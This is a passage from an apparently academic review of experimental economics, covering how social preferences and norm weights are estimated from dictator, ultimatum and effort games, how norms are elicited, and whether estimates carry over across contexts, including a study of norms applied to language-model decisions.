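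People also punish for reasons that have nothing to do with norms, such as spite or a dislike of having less than others. In the village, hungry neighbors might scold anyone who keeps his fish, whether or not there is a rule. The scolding would then be equally likely under all three possibilities, so the probability of the broad rule would stay at 16% instead of rising to 70%. Objections from people who had nothing to gain from the fish would be better evidence, but an observer who doesn't know what people want can't always tell who had nothing to gain.

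An observer who has correctly identified the norm still has to find out how much people care about it. A villager may share because she cares about the norm or only because she fears a scolding. The observer could check whether she still shares when she thinks nobody will find out. How harshly people scold depends both on how wrong they think an action is and on how willing they are to confront someone. If they are equally willing to confront people over every kind of violation, the observer can still rank the violations by how harshly people react.

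## Whether estimates from one situation predict another

Researchers who have estimated someone's β or norm weight usually want to use it to predict that person's choices in situations where they have no data. They can do so if the value is stable across situations, as height is. Otherwise, a β estimated from a dictator game may reveal little about how the same person bargains, or even how they play the next game in the same session.

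The successes described so far don't settle whether estimates from one situation predict choices in another. Krupka and Weber found similar weights in two experiments, but both were dictator games over $10. Bruhin and colleagues used choices in dictator games to predict choices in trust games, but in both kinds of game students chose between two divisions of points. Nobody has compared the donations made by Oliveira and colleagues' agents with people's own donations.

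### The same people in four games

In *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011) had 72 people at Royal Holloway, University of London, play four different games once each. Participants learned nothing about others' choices until the end, when the researchers paid them for one randomly selected game. The analysis covers the 61 people whose choices gave a clear α and β.

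The researchers estimated these parameters from two of the games. Participants said which offers they would accept as responders in an ultimatum game over £20, and the lowest of these determined α. To measure β, the researchers had each person choose 21 times between taking £20 while the other player got nothing and having both players get the same amount, which ranged from £0 to £20 each. If she is indifferent between the £20 and £x each, then 20 − 20β = x, so β = 1 − x/20. Someone who switches to the equal payment at about £8 each has a β of about 0.6.

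Blanco and colleagues tested whether these estimates predicted what the same people did in other games. One was a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. Both players get £14 if they cooperate and £10 if they defect, while a lone defector gets £17 and leaves the other with £7. If the first player cooperates, the second gets a utility of 14 from cooperating and 17 − 10β from defecting, so she should defect if her β is below 0.3. The same threshold applies in their public goods game, where contributing £1 costs a player 30p and reduces her lead by £1.

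| Decision, and who should make it according to the model | Should | Did | Did, among those who should | Did, among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer half as a proposer (β above 0.5) | 33 | 29 | 18 of 33 | 11 of 26 |
| Contribute nothing to the public good (β below 0.3) | 20 | 17 | 7 of 20 | 10 of 41 |
| Cooperate as first mover (α below 0.52) | 30 | 21 | 10 of 30 | 11 of 31 |
| Defect after the other cooperated (β below 0.3) | 20 | 38 | 16 of 20 | 22 of 41 |

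In the first three rows, the number of people the model predicts would make a decision does not differ significantly from the number who did, but they were largely different people. People with a β above 0.5 were hardly more likely than others to offer half, and α made no difference to who cooperated when moving first. In the last row, by contrast, far more people defected than the model predicts, but β did help predict who defected.

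An economist who looked only at totals would have been satisfied with the model. When Blanco and colleagues fitted a single pair of parameters to everyone's choices, they obtained an α of 0.91 and a β of 0.38, close to the averages of 0.85 and 0.315 that Fehr and Schmidt had assumed in 1999. The correlations between individuals' decisions look much less favorable:

| | β | Offer as proposer | Public good contribution | Cooperates first | Cooperates second |
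|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest acceptable offer (α) | −0.03 | 0.40 | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.19 |
| β | | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| Offer as proposer | | | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| Public good contribution | | | | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Cooperates first | | | | | 0.43 |

The five correlations of 0.34 or more are significant at the 1% level, so people were not choosing at random. But some of this consistency probably comes from beliefs about others. People who cooperated as second movers also tended to cooperate as first movers, which a dislike of inequality cannot easily explain. Blanco and colleagues suggest that people expect others to act as they would, and another of their experiments, which measured beliefs, supported this. The same tendency could explain why people who demand high offers also make them.

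About a third of the participants were consistent in a way that α and β don't capture. Nine people offered half, cooperated in both roles and contributed at least half their money to the public good, while eleven did none of these. The researchers suggest that both groups saw a norm of cooperating and expecting others to cooperate, which some followed and others broke. A norm weight might therefore carry over between games better than α or β does, but the experiment included no questions about norms.

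With 61 people, the correlation of 0.13 between β and offers could reflect a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.4. Each person also made most of these decisions only once, so chance may hide a stable preference. Suppose a person's generosity in a game is the sum of a general part that is the same in every game, a part specific to her in that game, and a part due to chance. If these parts are uncorrelated and each varies by the same amount in every game, a correlation of 0.13 between two games means that the general part accounts for 13% of the variation between people. If people played the same game again and their choices had a correlation of 0.6 with their earlier ones, another 47% of the variation would be specific to the person in that game and the other 40% would be due to chance.

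Blanco and colleagues did not repeat their games, so they cannot separate the last two parts. When Bruhin and colleagues repeated theirs three months later, most students stayed in the same type. That is good evidence that people's preferences in those games last, but it doesn't show that those preferences apply to other games.

### The dispute over Fehr and Schmidt's calibration

Economists had already argued about how much Fehr and Schmidt's parameters predict. Fehr and Schmidt chose a distribution of α and β to fit ultimatum games and used it to explain behavior in other games. They assumed that α is 0 for 30% of people, 1/2 for 30%, 1 for 30%, and 4 for 10%. In the ultimatum game, a responder with an α of 1 rejects offers below a third of the money, and one with an α of 4 rejects offers below four ninths.

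A proposer who offers a third should therefore expect 90% of responders to accept, so the offer is worth 0.9 × (2/3 − β/3) to her. All responders accept an offer of four ninths, so that offer is worth 5/9 − β/9. She prefers to offer four ninths once her β exceeds about 0.235, and half once it exceeds 0.5. The offers in earlier experiments thus divide proposers into three ranges of β.

These ranges depend on what proposers believe. If 20% of responders, instead of 10%, held out for four ninths, even a selfish proposer would offer it, because an 80% chance of keeping two thirds is worth less than keeping five ninths for certain. Proposers with a β of 0 and 0.4 would then make the same offer. Blanco and colleagues calculated from their data that a proposer who knew the true distribution of α should offer half, whatever her β, so β could not be inferred from offers.

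Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental economics*, used this work as a case study to argue for stricter standards and called for "a more skeptical attitude" toward broad claims about human behavior based on little data. Fehr and Schmidt (2010), in *On inequity aversion*, replied that the criticism was unsubstantiated. Eckel and Gintis (2010) defended the theory by pointing to a large body of other experiments suggesting that people dislike inequality. In their rejoinder, Binmore and Shaked maintained that neither reply had disputed any of their factual claims, and that Fehr and Schmidt's data did not support their claims for the theory.

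The two sides partly disagree about what a calibration should achieve. If one distribution fits several games, the theory can explain them together, which a theory of selfish players cannot do. But the theory predicts behavior in the other games only if the distribution is fixed before anyone looks at their results. Blanco and colleagues point out that Fehr and Schmidt added two assumptions to explain the results of other experiments: that no β exceeds 0.83, and that people with a high α tend to have a high β. Among Blanco and colleagues' 61 participants, seven had a β above 0.83, and α and β were unrelated.

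Blanco and colleagues' aggregate results support Fehr and Schmidt's model better than its critics might have expected, but they don't justify using a person's α and β from one game to predict her choices in another. Aggregate results may be enough for an economist who wants to know how many people will accept a new wage offer, but they aren't enough to show that a particular person is generous.

### From the laboratory to ordinary life

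A laboratory game differs more from ordinary life than it does from another game. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2019) found that people's choices in several games poorly explained both how the same people behaved in situations outside the laboratory and what they reported having done in the past.

People may still have a stable concern for others, because a single act outside the laboratory is a noisy measure too. Suppose that people's choices in a game correlate at 0.6 with their choices on another day, and that helping a stranger correlates at only 0.3 with helping on another occasion. Even if the same trait drove both, the correlation between the game and helping would be √(0.6 × 0.3), or about 0.42. Averaging many acts of helping would reduce the noise and test the games more fairly, but a researcher who wants to predict one act from one game can't do this.

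### When only the wording changes

Some changes in a situation leave every payoff the same. Capraro and colleagues collected experiments in which new wording changed what people did:

- People cooperated at different rates in a prisoner's dilemma depending on whether its name was "the community game" or "the Wall Street game".
- Responders in an ultimatum game turned down offers more often when the instructions called this "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when they called it "reducing the proposer's payoff".
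- In a game where one person chooses between an equal division among three people and an unequal one with a larger total, more people chose the larger total when its label was "more generous". More chose the equal division when its label was "more fair".

A utility function that depends only on payoffs can still explain the first result, because the name may change what players expect of each other. In a simultaneous version of the prisoner's dilemma from Blanco and colleagues' experiment, a player with an α and β of 0.5 gets a utility of 14 from cooperating if the other player cooperates and 2 if he defects. Defecting gives her 12 if he cooperates and 10 if he defects. She should therefore cooperate if she thinks he is more than 80% likely to cooperate. If the name "the community game" raises her estimate from 70% to 90%, she starts cooperating without any change in her preferences.

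That explanation does not work for the division among three people. The person who decides knows what everyone will get and doesn't have to guess what anyone else will do. If her utility depends only on payoffs, she has the same preference whatever the options are called. Assuming that she makes mistakes, dislikes risk or cares more about equality doesn't explain the effect of the labels either, because none of these depends on the labels.

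In experiments by Gneezy, many people told the truth when lying would have earned them more money, and they chose differently between the same payoffs when no lie was involved. Researchers can explain this by adding a term for honesty to the utility function. But an aversion to lying cannot explain why the label "more fair" affects choices when both labels are true.

The utility function with an appropriateness term, V(payoffs) + γ·N(action, context), can explain the effect of labels if labels change N. There is some evidence that they do. Capraro and colleagues report that in the ultimatum experiment, the wording affected choices by changing what people thought was morally right. They favor going further and defining utility over the descriptions of actions as well as over payoffs, which they call language-based preferences. Such a utility function can accommodate all the results.

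But a researcher could adjust the value of a word to fit any result, as she could with N. To predict choices under a new wording, she has to get that value from a source other than those choices. Capraro and colleagues suggest sentiment analysis, in which a computer program scores how positive or negative a text is. Appropriateness ratings are another possible source.

### A contest between norms and preferences

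Ratings may change with the context without helping to predict behavior. Gächter, Nosenzo and Sefton (2012) tested such ratings directly against Fehr and Schmidt's preferences in *Peer Effects in Pro-Social Behavior*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2013.

In one game, an employer pays each of two employees a wage of 16 or 32 points. The first employee chooses an effort from 1 to 4, and the second sees it before choosing her own. Each unit of effort earns the employer 10 points, and each unit above the first costs the employee 5. The first employee's effort does not affect the second's earnings. Yet when both received the high wage, the second employee's average effort was 1.42 if the first had chosen 1, and 2.07 if the first had chosen 4.

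A dislike of inequality can explain this. Suppose the first employee chooses an effort of 4, which leaves her with 17 points. The second employee has 32 points if she makes the least effort. Each further unit of effort costs her 5 points, but it reduces her lead over her coworker by 5 and her lead over the employer by 15. The three-person version of the model gives each comparison a weight of β/2, so each unit changes her utility by −5 + (β/2) × 20, which is positive when β is above 1/2. If her coworker chooses an effort of 1 instead, both employees start with 32 points, and working harder puts the second employee behind her coworker. Each unit then changes her utility by −5 − 2.5α + 7.5β, which is negative for any values that Fehr and Schmidt allow. A second employee with β above 1/2 should therefore work hard only if her coworker does.

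A norm can also explain it. Gächter and colleagues had 51 other people rate each effort using Krupka and Weber's method, scored from 0 to 3. Raters judged the second employee's minimal effort more harshly when the first employee worked harder, giving it 0.65 when the first chose an effort of 1 and 0.14 when the first chose 4. Their rating of her maximal effort rose from 2.04 to 2.96.

To compare the explanations, the researchers used a conditional logit model, which applies the logit choice rule to several options at once. The probability of each effort is proportional to exp(U), where

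U = θ₁·(own payoff) + θ₂·(inequality) + θ₃·(average rating).

Inequality here is the gap between the employee and her coworker plus the gap between her and the employer. The researchers fitted the model to 55 employees' choices in four situations, with and without the last two terms. A log-likelihood closer to zero means a better fit.

| Terms in the model | Log-likelihood | Effort if coworker chose 1 | Effort if coworker chose 4 |
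|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | −196.3 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| Own payoff and rating | −189.9 | 1.41 | 1.62 |
| Own payoff and inequality | −175.3 | 1.31 | 2.03 |
| All three | −175.3 | 1.31 | 2.03 |
| *Observed* | | *1.42* | *2.07* |

The two effort columns are for employees who both received the high wage. The ratings improve on a model of selfish employees but add almost nothing once the model includes inequality. The estimate of θ₃ in the full model is −0.02, with a standard error of about 0.4.

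Two further versions of the game produced stronger evidence against the ratings. In one, a random draw decided which employee's wage and effort would count, so payoffs never depended on both employees' efforts at once. The preference model then predicts that the second employee will ignore the first one's effort. Raters still thought she should work harder when her coworker did, by about as much as in the original game. The 51 employees who played this version hardly responded to their coworker, and their average effort rose by a statistically insignificant 0.18. In the other version, the second employee's high wage was 30 instead of 32. The preference model predicts a weaker effect here, but raters again did not see the norm as weaker. Effort rose by 0.24 instead of 0.65, a difference that just missed statistical significance.

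These results count against the claim that an appropriateness rating is generally the missing part of the utility function, because the norm the raters described had little effect on what the players did. Gächter, Gerhards and Nosenzo found something similar in dictator games, where learning about peers strongly changed people's ratings of fair sharing but had only a limited effect on how much they shared. They suggest that people differ both in what they consider right and in how willing they are to do it, which an average rating would hide.

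The preference model did less well than the table suggests. Gächter and colleagues fitted new weights to each version of the game, and tests clearly rejected equal weights across the three. Dividing the weight on inequality by the weight on own payoff gives the number of points an employee would give up to reduce inequality by one point. This was 0.21 in the original game, 0.12 with slightly unequal wages, and 0.08 with the random draw. The share of second employees who ever chose more than the minimum effort fell from 60% in the original game to 29% with the random draw, although the model requires the same β of 1/2 in both. The researchers assigned students from the same pool to the two later versions, so differences between the participants are an unlikely explanation.

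The norm model's estimates were no more consistent across versions of the game. The amount people would give up for one more point of appropriateness was 2.9 in the original version and less than 1 in the other two, although these estimates are imprecise. The comparison therefore shows that inequality explains choices within each version better than appropriateness ratings do, but not that either model's weight carries over to another version.

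The preference model also does not explain every effect of peers. *Peer effects and social preferences in voluntary cooperation*, by Thöni and Gächter, reports a related experiment in which employees followed a coworker who did little but not one who did a lot. Most major theories of social preferences predict either no relationship or a negative one between coworkers' efforts, and the theories that allow a positive relationship could not explain most of the observations. The paper lists norm following as one possible explanation, along with conformity and a wish for social esteem.

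### When a language model makes the offer

Ratings can help predict behavior in a new context only if they change with the context. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* tested whether they do by changing who makes the decision while keeping the payoffs the same. Participants rated either a person's decisions or those of a language model to which a person had delegated the task. The two experiments used representative samples from Britain and the United States, with 2,658 participants in total. In the dictator game, each participant used Krupka and Weber's method to rate all eleven ways to divide £10.

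Raters judged a language model's divisions as less appropriate than the same divisions by a person, although the most common answer was the same for both. In the ultimatum game, they considered it more appropriate to reject an offer from a language model than one from a person, but they did not consider a rejection less appropriate when a language model made it. People apparently apply different norms to a language model that divides money, but do not object to one that enforces fairness by rejecting offers.

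So ratings change when only the decision-maker changes, which a utility function defined on final payoffs does not allow. The direction of the change also fits other experiments that the paper cites, in which people demanded higher offers from a language model than from a person. However, those results were already known, and the raters did not have to decide whether to accept an offer themselves. Whether the change matters also depends on its size. With the norm weight of 1.86 that Krupka and Weber estimated, a change of 0.1 in the gap between two actions' ratings would raise the share choosing one of them from 50% to only about 55%.

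### What a fair test requires

The contexts a researcher picks can favor one model over the other. Comparing only giving and taking games with the same payoffs favors the norm model, while changing how payoffs compare but not what people consider right favors the preference model. The researcher should therefore choose contexts that vary both, before seeing any ratings or choices from them.

She would then fit both models to choices in some of the contexts and fix their weights. For each remaining context, people who will not play would rate the actions before anyone plays, so that she cannot adjust the norm to the result. If the game involves guessing what others will do, both models should use the same measured beliefs. She would then compare the probabilities the two models assign to the same new choices. Extra parameters would not automatically help either model, because their values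 would already be fixed.

The invented giving and taking games show how the scoring works. For a third version, a model based on payoffs alone predicts that about 65% of people will split the money equally, the average share in the first two versions. The norm model predicts 49%. Suppose 55 out of 100 people split equally. That result is about four times as likely under the norm model as under the payoff model, which is weak evidence for the norm model. If 550 out of 1,000 people split equally, the result is over a million times as likely under the norm model.

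But the thousand people all played the same version, so the ratings may happen to be accurate for that version and fail in the next, as they did when Gächter and colleagues let a random draw decide whose effort counted. To find out, the researcher would need more versions of the game, even if fewer people played each one. If the same people also played several versions, she could check whether a person's weights from the earlier versions predict that person's choices in the later ones, as well as how many people choose each option.

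## Whether elicited norms measure what they should

Appropriateness ratings help to explain choices only if they measure something other than the choices. Suppose nobody in the invented giving and taking games cares about norms, and for some unrelated reason 60% split the money equally in the giving game and 70% in the taking game. Raters who know roughly what people do, and who think common behavior is proper, might rate splitting the money above keeping it all by 1.2 points in the giving game and 1.4 in the taking game. A researcher would then estimate a norm weight of 2.21, as before, although the true weight is 0.

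Raters may also misunderstand the task, answer in a way that excuses their own conduct, or mean different things by "very inappropriate". Economists have tested for most of these problems.

### Three methods compared

In *Measuring Norms*, Bogliacino, Aycinena and Kimbrough (2023) compared Krupka and Weber's coordination game, in which raters earn money for matching the most common rating, with Bicchieri and Xiao's two-step method, in which people state their own view and then guess how others answered. They added a method of their own, binarized scoring, which asks for the whole distribution of normative beliefs. A participant might answer that 50% of people find an action very inappropriate, 30% find it somewhat inappropriate and 20% find it somewhat appropriate. A more accurate answer gives her a better chance of winning a fixed prize. If accuracy instead increased the amount she earned,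 a participant who dislikes risk would hedge by spreading the percentages more evenly than she believes.

The researchers put the norms from each method into a utility function and used it to predict choices in three dictator games, which differed in who held the money at the start. Norms from the coordination game predicted choices best, even though that method elicits only the most common rating rather than the full distribution. Perhaps people find one rating easier to give than a set of percentages.

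They also described everyday situations to participants, to test whether each method could recover existing norms. All three could, but the coordination game was less prone to false positives. Charness and colleagues explain that a false positive occurs when a method finds a shared norm even though every available action is neutral. Suppose a building has two identical staircases and nobody minds which one people use. If participants must say which staircase people ought to take, they have to pick one, and a researcher may mistake a slight majority for a norm. In the coordination game, participants rate each staircase separately, so they can call both very appropriate.

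### The taking game with a new sample

In *Measuring social norm variation across contexts*, Huffman, Kohno and colleagues (2025) repeated Krupka and Weber's ratings of the standard and bully games with 751 people from a representative American sample. They randomly assigned each person to one game and one of five rating tasks. Some people gave their own judgment of what is socially appropriate. Others guessed the most common judgment in that first group, as in the second step of Bicchieri and Xiao's method, and the rest played the coordination game. The researchers paid only some of the guessers and coordination players for correct answers.

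They then fitted the utility function to the choices of Krupka and Weber's 106 dictators, using the ratings from each task in turn. In the table below, the second numerical column gives the average number of wrong answers to a question about how to do the task. A log-likelihood closer to zero means a better fit.

| Rating task | Drop in ratings when dictators take | Wrong answers | Log-likelihood |
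|---|---|---|---|
| Own judgment, unpaid | 0.43 | 0.07 | −206.9 |
| Guess of others' judgments, paid | 0.36 | 0.16 | −208.7 |
| Guess of others' judgments, unpaid | 0.27 | 0.24 | −208.6 |
| Coordination game, paid | 0.22 | 0.39 | −207.8 |
| Coordination game, unpaid | 0.17 | 0.55 | −209.3 |

The drop is the average for divisions that leave the dictator with $6 or more. Under every method, raters judged taking less appropriate than giving, and only 3 of the 22 ratings from the paid coordination game differed significantly from the 2013 ratings. This strongly supports Krupka and Weber's finding, since the new raters were older and more varied, and took part online.

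The evidence that unpaid judgments predict best is much weaker. The 2013 choices are only about two and a half times as likely with these judgments as with the new ratings from the paid coordination game. The researchers also estimated the weights from the same choices they used to judge the fit, so the comparison doesn't test how well any of the methods predicts new choices. This result therefore doesn't seriously conflict with Bogliacino and colleagues' finding, which came from games that did not include the bully version.

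It also doesn't show that people follow their personal normative beliefs. The instructions defined socially appropriate behavior as what most people agree is correct, so even people giving their "own judgment" were partly judging what others think. Huffman and colleagues warn that unpaid answers may work less well where norms are controversial.

How norms are elicited still matters when a researcher estimates the norm weight by comparing the two games. The rating of an equal split hardly changed between the games, so its lead over selfish divisions grows by about 0.43 points when people report their own judgments but only 0.22 when they are paid to coordinate their ratings. The same choices therefore imply a norm weight about twice as large with the coordination ratings.

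Huffman and colleagues suggest that the coordination game understates the difference between the two games. Raters who are unsure how others will answer may fall back on the payoffs, which are the same in both. Almost half of the people who played the coordination game failed the comprehension question on their first attempt, although they had to answer it correctly to continue.

But people's beliefs about others may really differ less between the games than their own views do. *Perceived Social Norms and Information Disclosure* (Lin, 2026) models how people form these beliefs. In the model, nobody knows exactly what is appropriate, so each person combines a starting view that everyone shares with a private impression of the situation. Suppose the shared starting view is that the recipient should end up with $4, and impressions average $3 in the giving game and $5 in the taking game. If people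 weight the two equally, their own judgments average $3.50 and $4.50.

To guess what others think, each person reasons that their impressions probably lie near her own judgment and that they, too, combine those impressions with the starting view. These guesses therefore average $3.75 and $4.25, so the difference between the games shrinks from $1 to 50 cents, although nobody has misunderstood anything. If people comply with what they think others consider right, the smaller difference is the correct one to use.

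### Dishonest answers

Participants aren't paid for honesty in the first step of the two-step method, so they may claim to hold more respectable views than they do. In their earlier paper *Measuring Norms* (2022), Aycinena, Bogliacino and Kimbrough tested this by varying the threat that third parties would punish participants for the views they reported about a dictator game, which gave some of them a reason to lie. The effect on the measured norm was small and not statistically significant.

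Aycinena and colleagues also found that how much such lies matter depends on who knows about the pressure to lie. Suppose 60 of 100 people think dictators should share, and 20 of the other 40 pretend to agree. The researcher will overestimate support for sharing by 20 people. In the second step, a participant who doesn't know about the pressure may guess 60, the number she believes really support sharing. A participant who knows about it will guess 80 to win the money, and the researcher will mistake this for her normative expectation. The second step therefore goes wrong only when participants know that others had a reason to lie and take it into account.

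People might also adjust their answers to suit the person asking. Fallucchi, Fromell and Nosenzo (2026), in *Incentivizing social norm elicitation*, asked 1,497 British men to guess how other men would rate behavior such as career-based sexism. A random half saw a photograph of a female researcher, and the rest saw a male one. The men expected women to judge this behavior more harshly than men do, so those who wanted to please a female researcher should have given lower ratings. But the two groups gave almost the same ratings, even though they earned nothing for accuracy.

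### Coordinating on something other than the norm

In the coordination game, raters earn money for agreeing, whatever they agree on. The method assumes that the norm will be the focal point, and Charness and colleagues describe this assumption as the main difference from the two-step method. If another answer stands out more, payment could make the ratings a worse measure of the norm.

Fallucchi and colleagues tested this with a story about a doctor who ignores a beggar. The story mentions an article suggesting that people consider ignoring beggars very appropriate. Raters who only wanted to agree could all have taken this as a cue to answer "very appropriate". But raters who could earn £1 for matching the most common answer gave the doctor's behaviour an average rating of 0.29, and those who could earn nothing gave it 0.28. So payment did not make raters rely more on the cue, though the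 cue may have influenced both groups, since both read it.

Earlier experiments support the same conclusion. Fallucchi and Nosenzo attached smiley faces and geometric shapes to the possible answers, and the ratings changed only when there was no clear norm. König-Kersting (2024), in *On the robustness of social norm elicitation*, found no significant differences in ratings of the dictator game between versions of the task with different instructions and payments.

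Together, these results make it unlikely that raters of an ordinary dictator game are agreeing on something unrelated to the norm. They are less reassuring about actions such as opting out of the game, on which Krupka and Weber's raters disagreed. Without a clear norm, raters have more reason to coordinate on some other cue, and the average rating of such an action can greatly affect the estimated norm weight.

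### Ratings that suit the rater

A dictator who has kept the money may prefer to think that keeping it was acceptable. If dictators adjust their ratings to fit their choices, the researcher will find that those who consider selfishness acceptable are more selfish, and may wrongly conclude that the norm influenced their choices.

In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games: Spectators vs. Stakeholders*, Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014) had 38 pairs of students play a dictator game and then rate the dictator's options. Dictators earned money for matching another dictator's rating, and recipients for matching another recipient's. Another 38 students rated the options without having played.

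| Dictator / recipient | Had not played | Dictators | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10 / €0 | −0.81 | −0.86 | −0.84 |
| €8 / €2 | −0.44 | −0.39 | −0.35 |
| €6 / €4 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| €5 / €5 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The three groups' ratings did not differ significantly for any of the eleven divisions. But the groups were small, and the margin of error on each difference is about 0.2 points. Ratings of selfish divisions differed by only 0.10 to 0.26 points between Krupka and Weber's standard and bully games, so the experiment could easily have missed a bias large enough to matter.

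Comparing roles also can't show whether selfish dictators gave different ratings from generous ones. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov found such a difference between rule-breakers and rule-followers. Erkut and colleagues contrast their result with an experiment by Rustichini and Villeval, who asked people for their personal views of fairness before and after playing. People who had violated their earlier standard tended to change it. Erkut and colleagues think that personal views are easier to change than beliefs about what others consider appropriate.

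A larger experiment by Fallucchi and colleagues suggests that payment also helps. Participants copied ten strings of letters and digits. The researchers then told most of them, at random, that they had done better or worse than someone else, choosing the other person to make this true. Participants then rated giving a 50p bonus to whoever had done better. They were supposed to guess the most common rating, so their own results should not have affected their ratings.

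| | Would win the bonus | Would lose the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid ratings (1,504 people) | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Paid ratings (1,008 people) | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The bias in the unpaid ratings was small. With Krupka and Weber's norm weight of 1.86, a shift of 0.08 points would raise the share choosing one of two options from 50% to about 54%. The bias disappeared when participants could earn £1 for a correct guess, but the estimated effect of payment is imprecise. The researchers also collected the paid and unpaid ratings on different days instead of randomly assigning payment.

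Removing the bias from the ratings may not remove it from the beliefs people act on. A dictator may report the group's norm accurately when she is paid to, but still tell herself that nobody would object to her keeping the money. The paid rating would then measure the group's norm better than it measures the belief behind her choice.

### Several norms in one population

An average rating describes no one well if people disagree. Suppose a person can take action A or action B, and half the raters call each action very appropriate while half call it very inappropriate. Perhaps half the raters approve of A and condemn B and the other half think the opposite, or perhaps half approve of both actions and half condemn both.

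These two populations have the same distribution of ratings for each action, and so the same average ratings, but they behave differently. With equal payoffs and a norm weight of 1.86, people in the first population choose the action they approve of 98% of the time, while people in the second have no norm-based reason to prefer either action. Half of each population chooses A. If A then pays $1 more, Krupka and Weber's weight on money implies that the share choosing A rises to only 52% in the first population but to 66% in the second. A researcher who knew only the ratings of each action could not tell which increase to expect.

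In *Measuring Norm Pluralism and Tolerance*, Panizza, Dimant and colleagues (2023) therefore measured whole sets of judgments. In their Norm-Drawing Task, a participant draws a line across all the possible actions to show how appropriate each one is according to one view. She can add a line for every other view she thinks people hold. She then distributes tokens among the lines to show how common she thinks each view is, and a more accurate distribution gives her a better chance of winning money.

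Participants drew four or five views on average, even for the dictator game. Those who had drawn only one view punished norm violations more often and more severely than those who had drawn several. This makes it harder to infer norms from punishment, because an observer who sees little punishment may conclude that people have no norms when they recognize several.

A task designed to elicit several views may encourage people to think of more than they otherwise would, so the number of views is less informative than the link with punishment. Panizza and colleagues do cite some independent evidence, a study that found five types of raters behind the usual average ratings in the dictator game. But those ratings came from the coordination game, where everyone tries to give the most common answer. The types could therefore reflect mistakes or uncertainty about which view is most common, as well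 as real differences of opinion.

If there are several norms, a researcher who uses the average rating for everyone may also conclude that people differ in how much they care about norms, when they differ only in what they think the norm is.

### When behavior shapes the norm

People who learn that an action is common may come to think that others approve of it. Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024) showed this in *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs*, which reports six studies with 2,671 participants. Participants first said how much others approved of a behavior and how moral it was. They then learned that either 80% or 20% of people did it, and answered again.

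Participants who heard that the behavior was common thought others approved of it more, and those who heard it was uncommon thought others approved less. Hearing that it was common had the larger effect. Participants changed their minds more about fairness and conventions than about harming people, and more about what is moral for others than about what is moral for themselves.

Dictator games are also about fairness, so the invented raters who judge by what most people do are plausible. People who rate actions before anyone plays can't see the results, but they still know from experience how people usually share. Ratings don't simply follow behavior, though. In the experiment by Gächter and colleagues, raters thought the second employee should work harder when her coworker did, even in the version where employees hardly responded to each other.

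Lin shows how people could learn a norm from behavior. In one version of the model, people give a fixed amount less than they think others consider right, because giving costs money. Suppose they think others consider $4.50 right but give only $3.50. Someone who sees the gifts and knows how much people care about the norm can add the missing dollar. If she thinks people care more than they do, she will add too little and underestimate the norm. People who watch each other face the same difficulty as a researcher who has only choice data, since a small gift may reflect a norm of giving little or little concern for a norm of giving more.

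A researcher may measure people's beliefs about a norm correctly and still misjudge how much the norm influences their choices. Suppose generous people make sharing common, and everyone then concludes that sharing is proper. Giving will rise together with ratings of how proper sharing is, even if beliefs about the norm affect nobody's choices.

### What one point on the scale is worth

Ratings have no natural unit. Krupka and Weber scored the four answers −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1. If they had scored them −2, −2/3, 2/3 and 2, the estimated norm weight would have fallen from 1.86 to 0.93, and the model would have predicted exactly the same choices. People would still have been willing to give up about $5.66 to do something very appropriate instead of very inappropriate.

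Huffman and colleagues scored the two middle answers −0.3 and 0.3, which makes the step between them slightly smaller than the steps at either end. Multiplying every rating by the same number can't make the steps equal, so this scoring can change the model's predictions as well as the weight.

Even if researchers use one scoring system everywhere, they can't make people use the rating words in the same way. Suppose dictators in two countries would give up the same amount to split $10 equally instead of keeping it all, but raters use strong language in the first country and mild language in the second.

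| | First country | Second country |
|---|---|---|
| Would give up to split equally | $4 | $4 |
| Gap between the two ratings | 1.6 points | 0.8 points |
| Estimated value of one point | $2.50 | $5 |

The choices and ratings fit two explanations. People in the second country may care just as much about an equally strict norm but describe violations more mildly. Or, if the words mean the same in both countries, people in the second care twice as much about a norm that is half as strict. A researcher therefore can't conclude from the choices and ratings alone that they care twice as much. Paying raters to agree doesn't show which explanation is right, because raters earn money by using words as other people in their own country do.

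The researcher could ask raters in both countries about another action, such as stealing a wallet. If the first country's raters scored it −1 and the second's −0.5, she might double all the second country's ratings. The estimated value of one point would then be $2.50 in both countries. But she would have to assume that people in both countries consider the theft equally wrong, which is the kind of thing she wanted to find out.

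She can still use the weights within one country, as long as people there use the words the same way in every situation. She can also compare the $4 that people in each country would give up. But she needs a common scale to divide that amount into concern for the norm and strictness of the norm. Krupka and Weber's claim that people care about norms about equally across experiments similarly depends on a point meaning the same in each game.

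### What random assignment adds

Elicitation shows what people believe about a norm, but those beliefs may depend on their preferences, their past choices or what they have seen others do. A researcher can create differences in belief that have none of these causes by randomly choosing who receives truthful information about what others approve of. She can also use these differences to test whether a norm weight estimated from ratings is right.

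In the giving game, 60% of people split the money equally, and the estimated norm weight was 2.21. Suppose the researcher tells a random half of a new group how strongly others disapprove of keeping everything, and this widens the gap they perceive between the two actions by 0.3 points. If the estimate is right, the log odds of an equal split should rise by 0.66, and 74% should split the money equally. If only 65% do, the log odds have risen by 0.21 and the norm weight is about 0.7. About two thirds of the original estimate would then have come from something other than the influence of the norm, such as raters who inferred the norm from behavior.

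The researcher has to measure beliefs after the message, because the same information can change them by different amounts. Lin compares messages about what earlier participants considered right with messages about what those participants thought others considered right. The table shows how much the recipient's belief about the norm rises when the average in the message is $1 higher, assuming ten earlier participants and the same equal weights as before.

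| Average reported in the message | Only she sees it | Her whole group sees it |
|---|---|---|
| What earlier participants considered right | $0.83 | $1.81 |
| What they thought others considered right | $1.67 | $3.61 |

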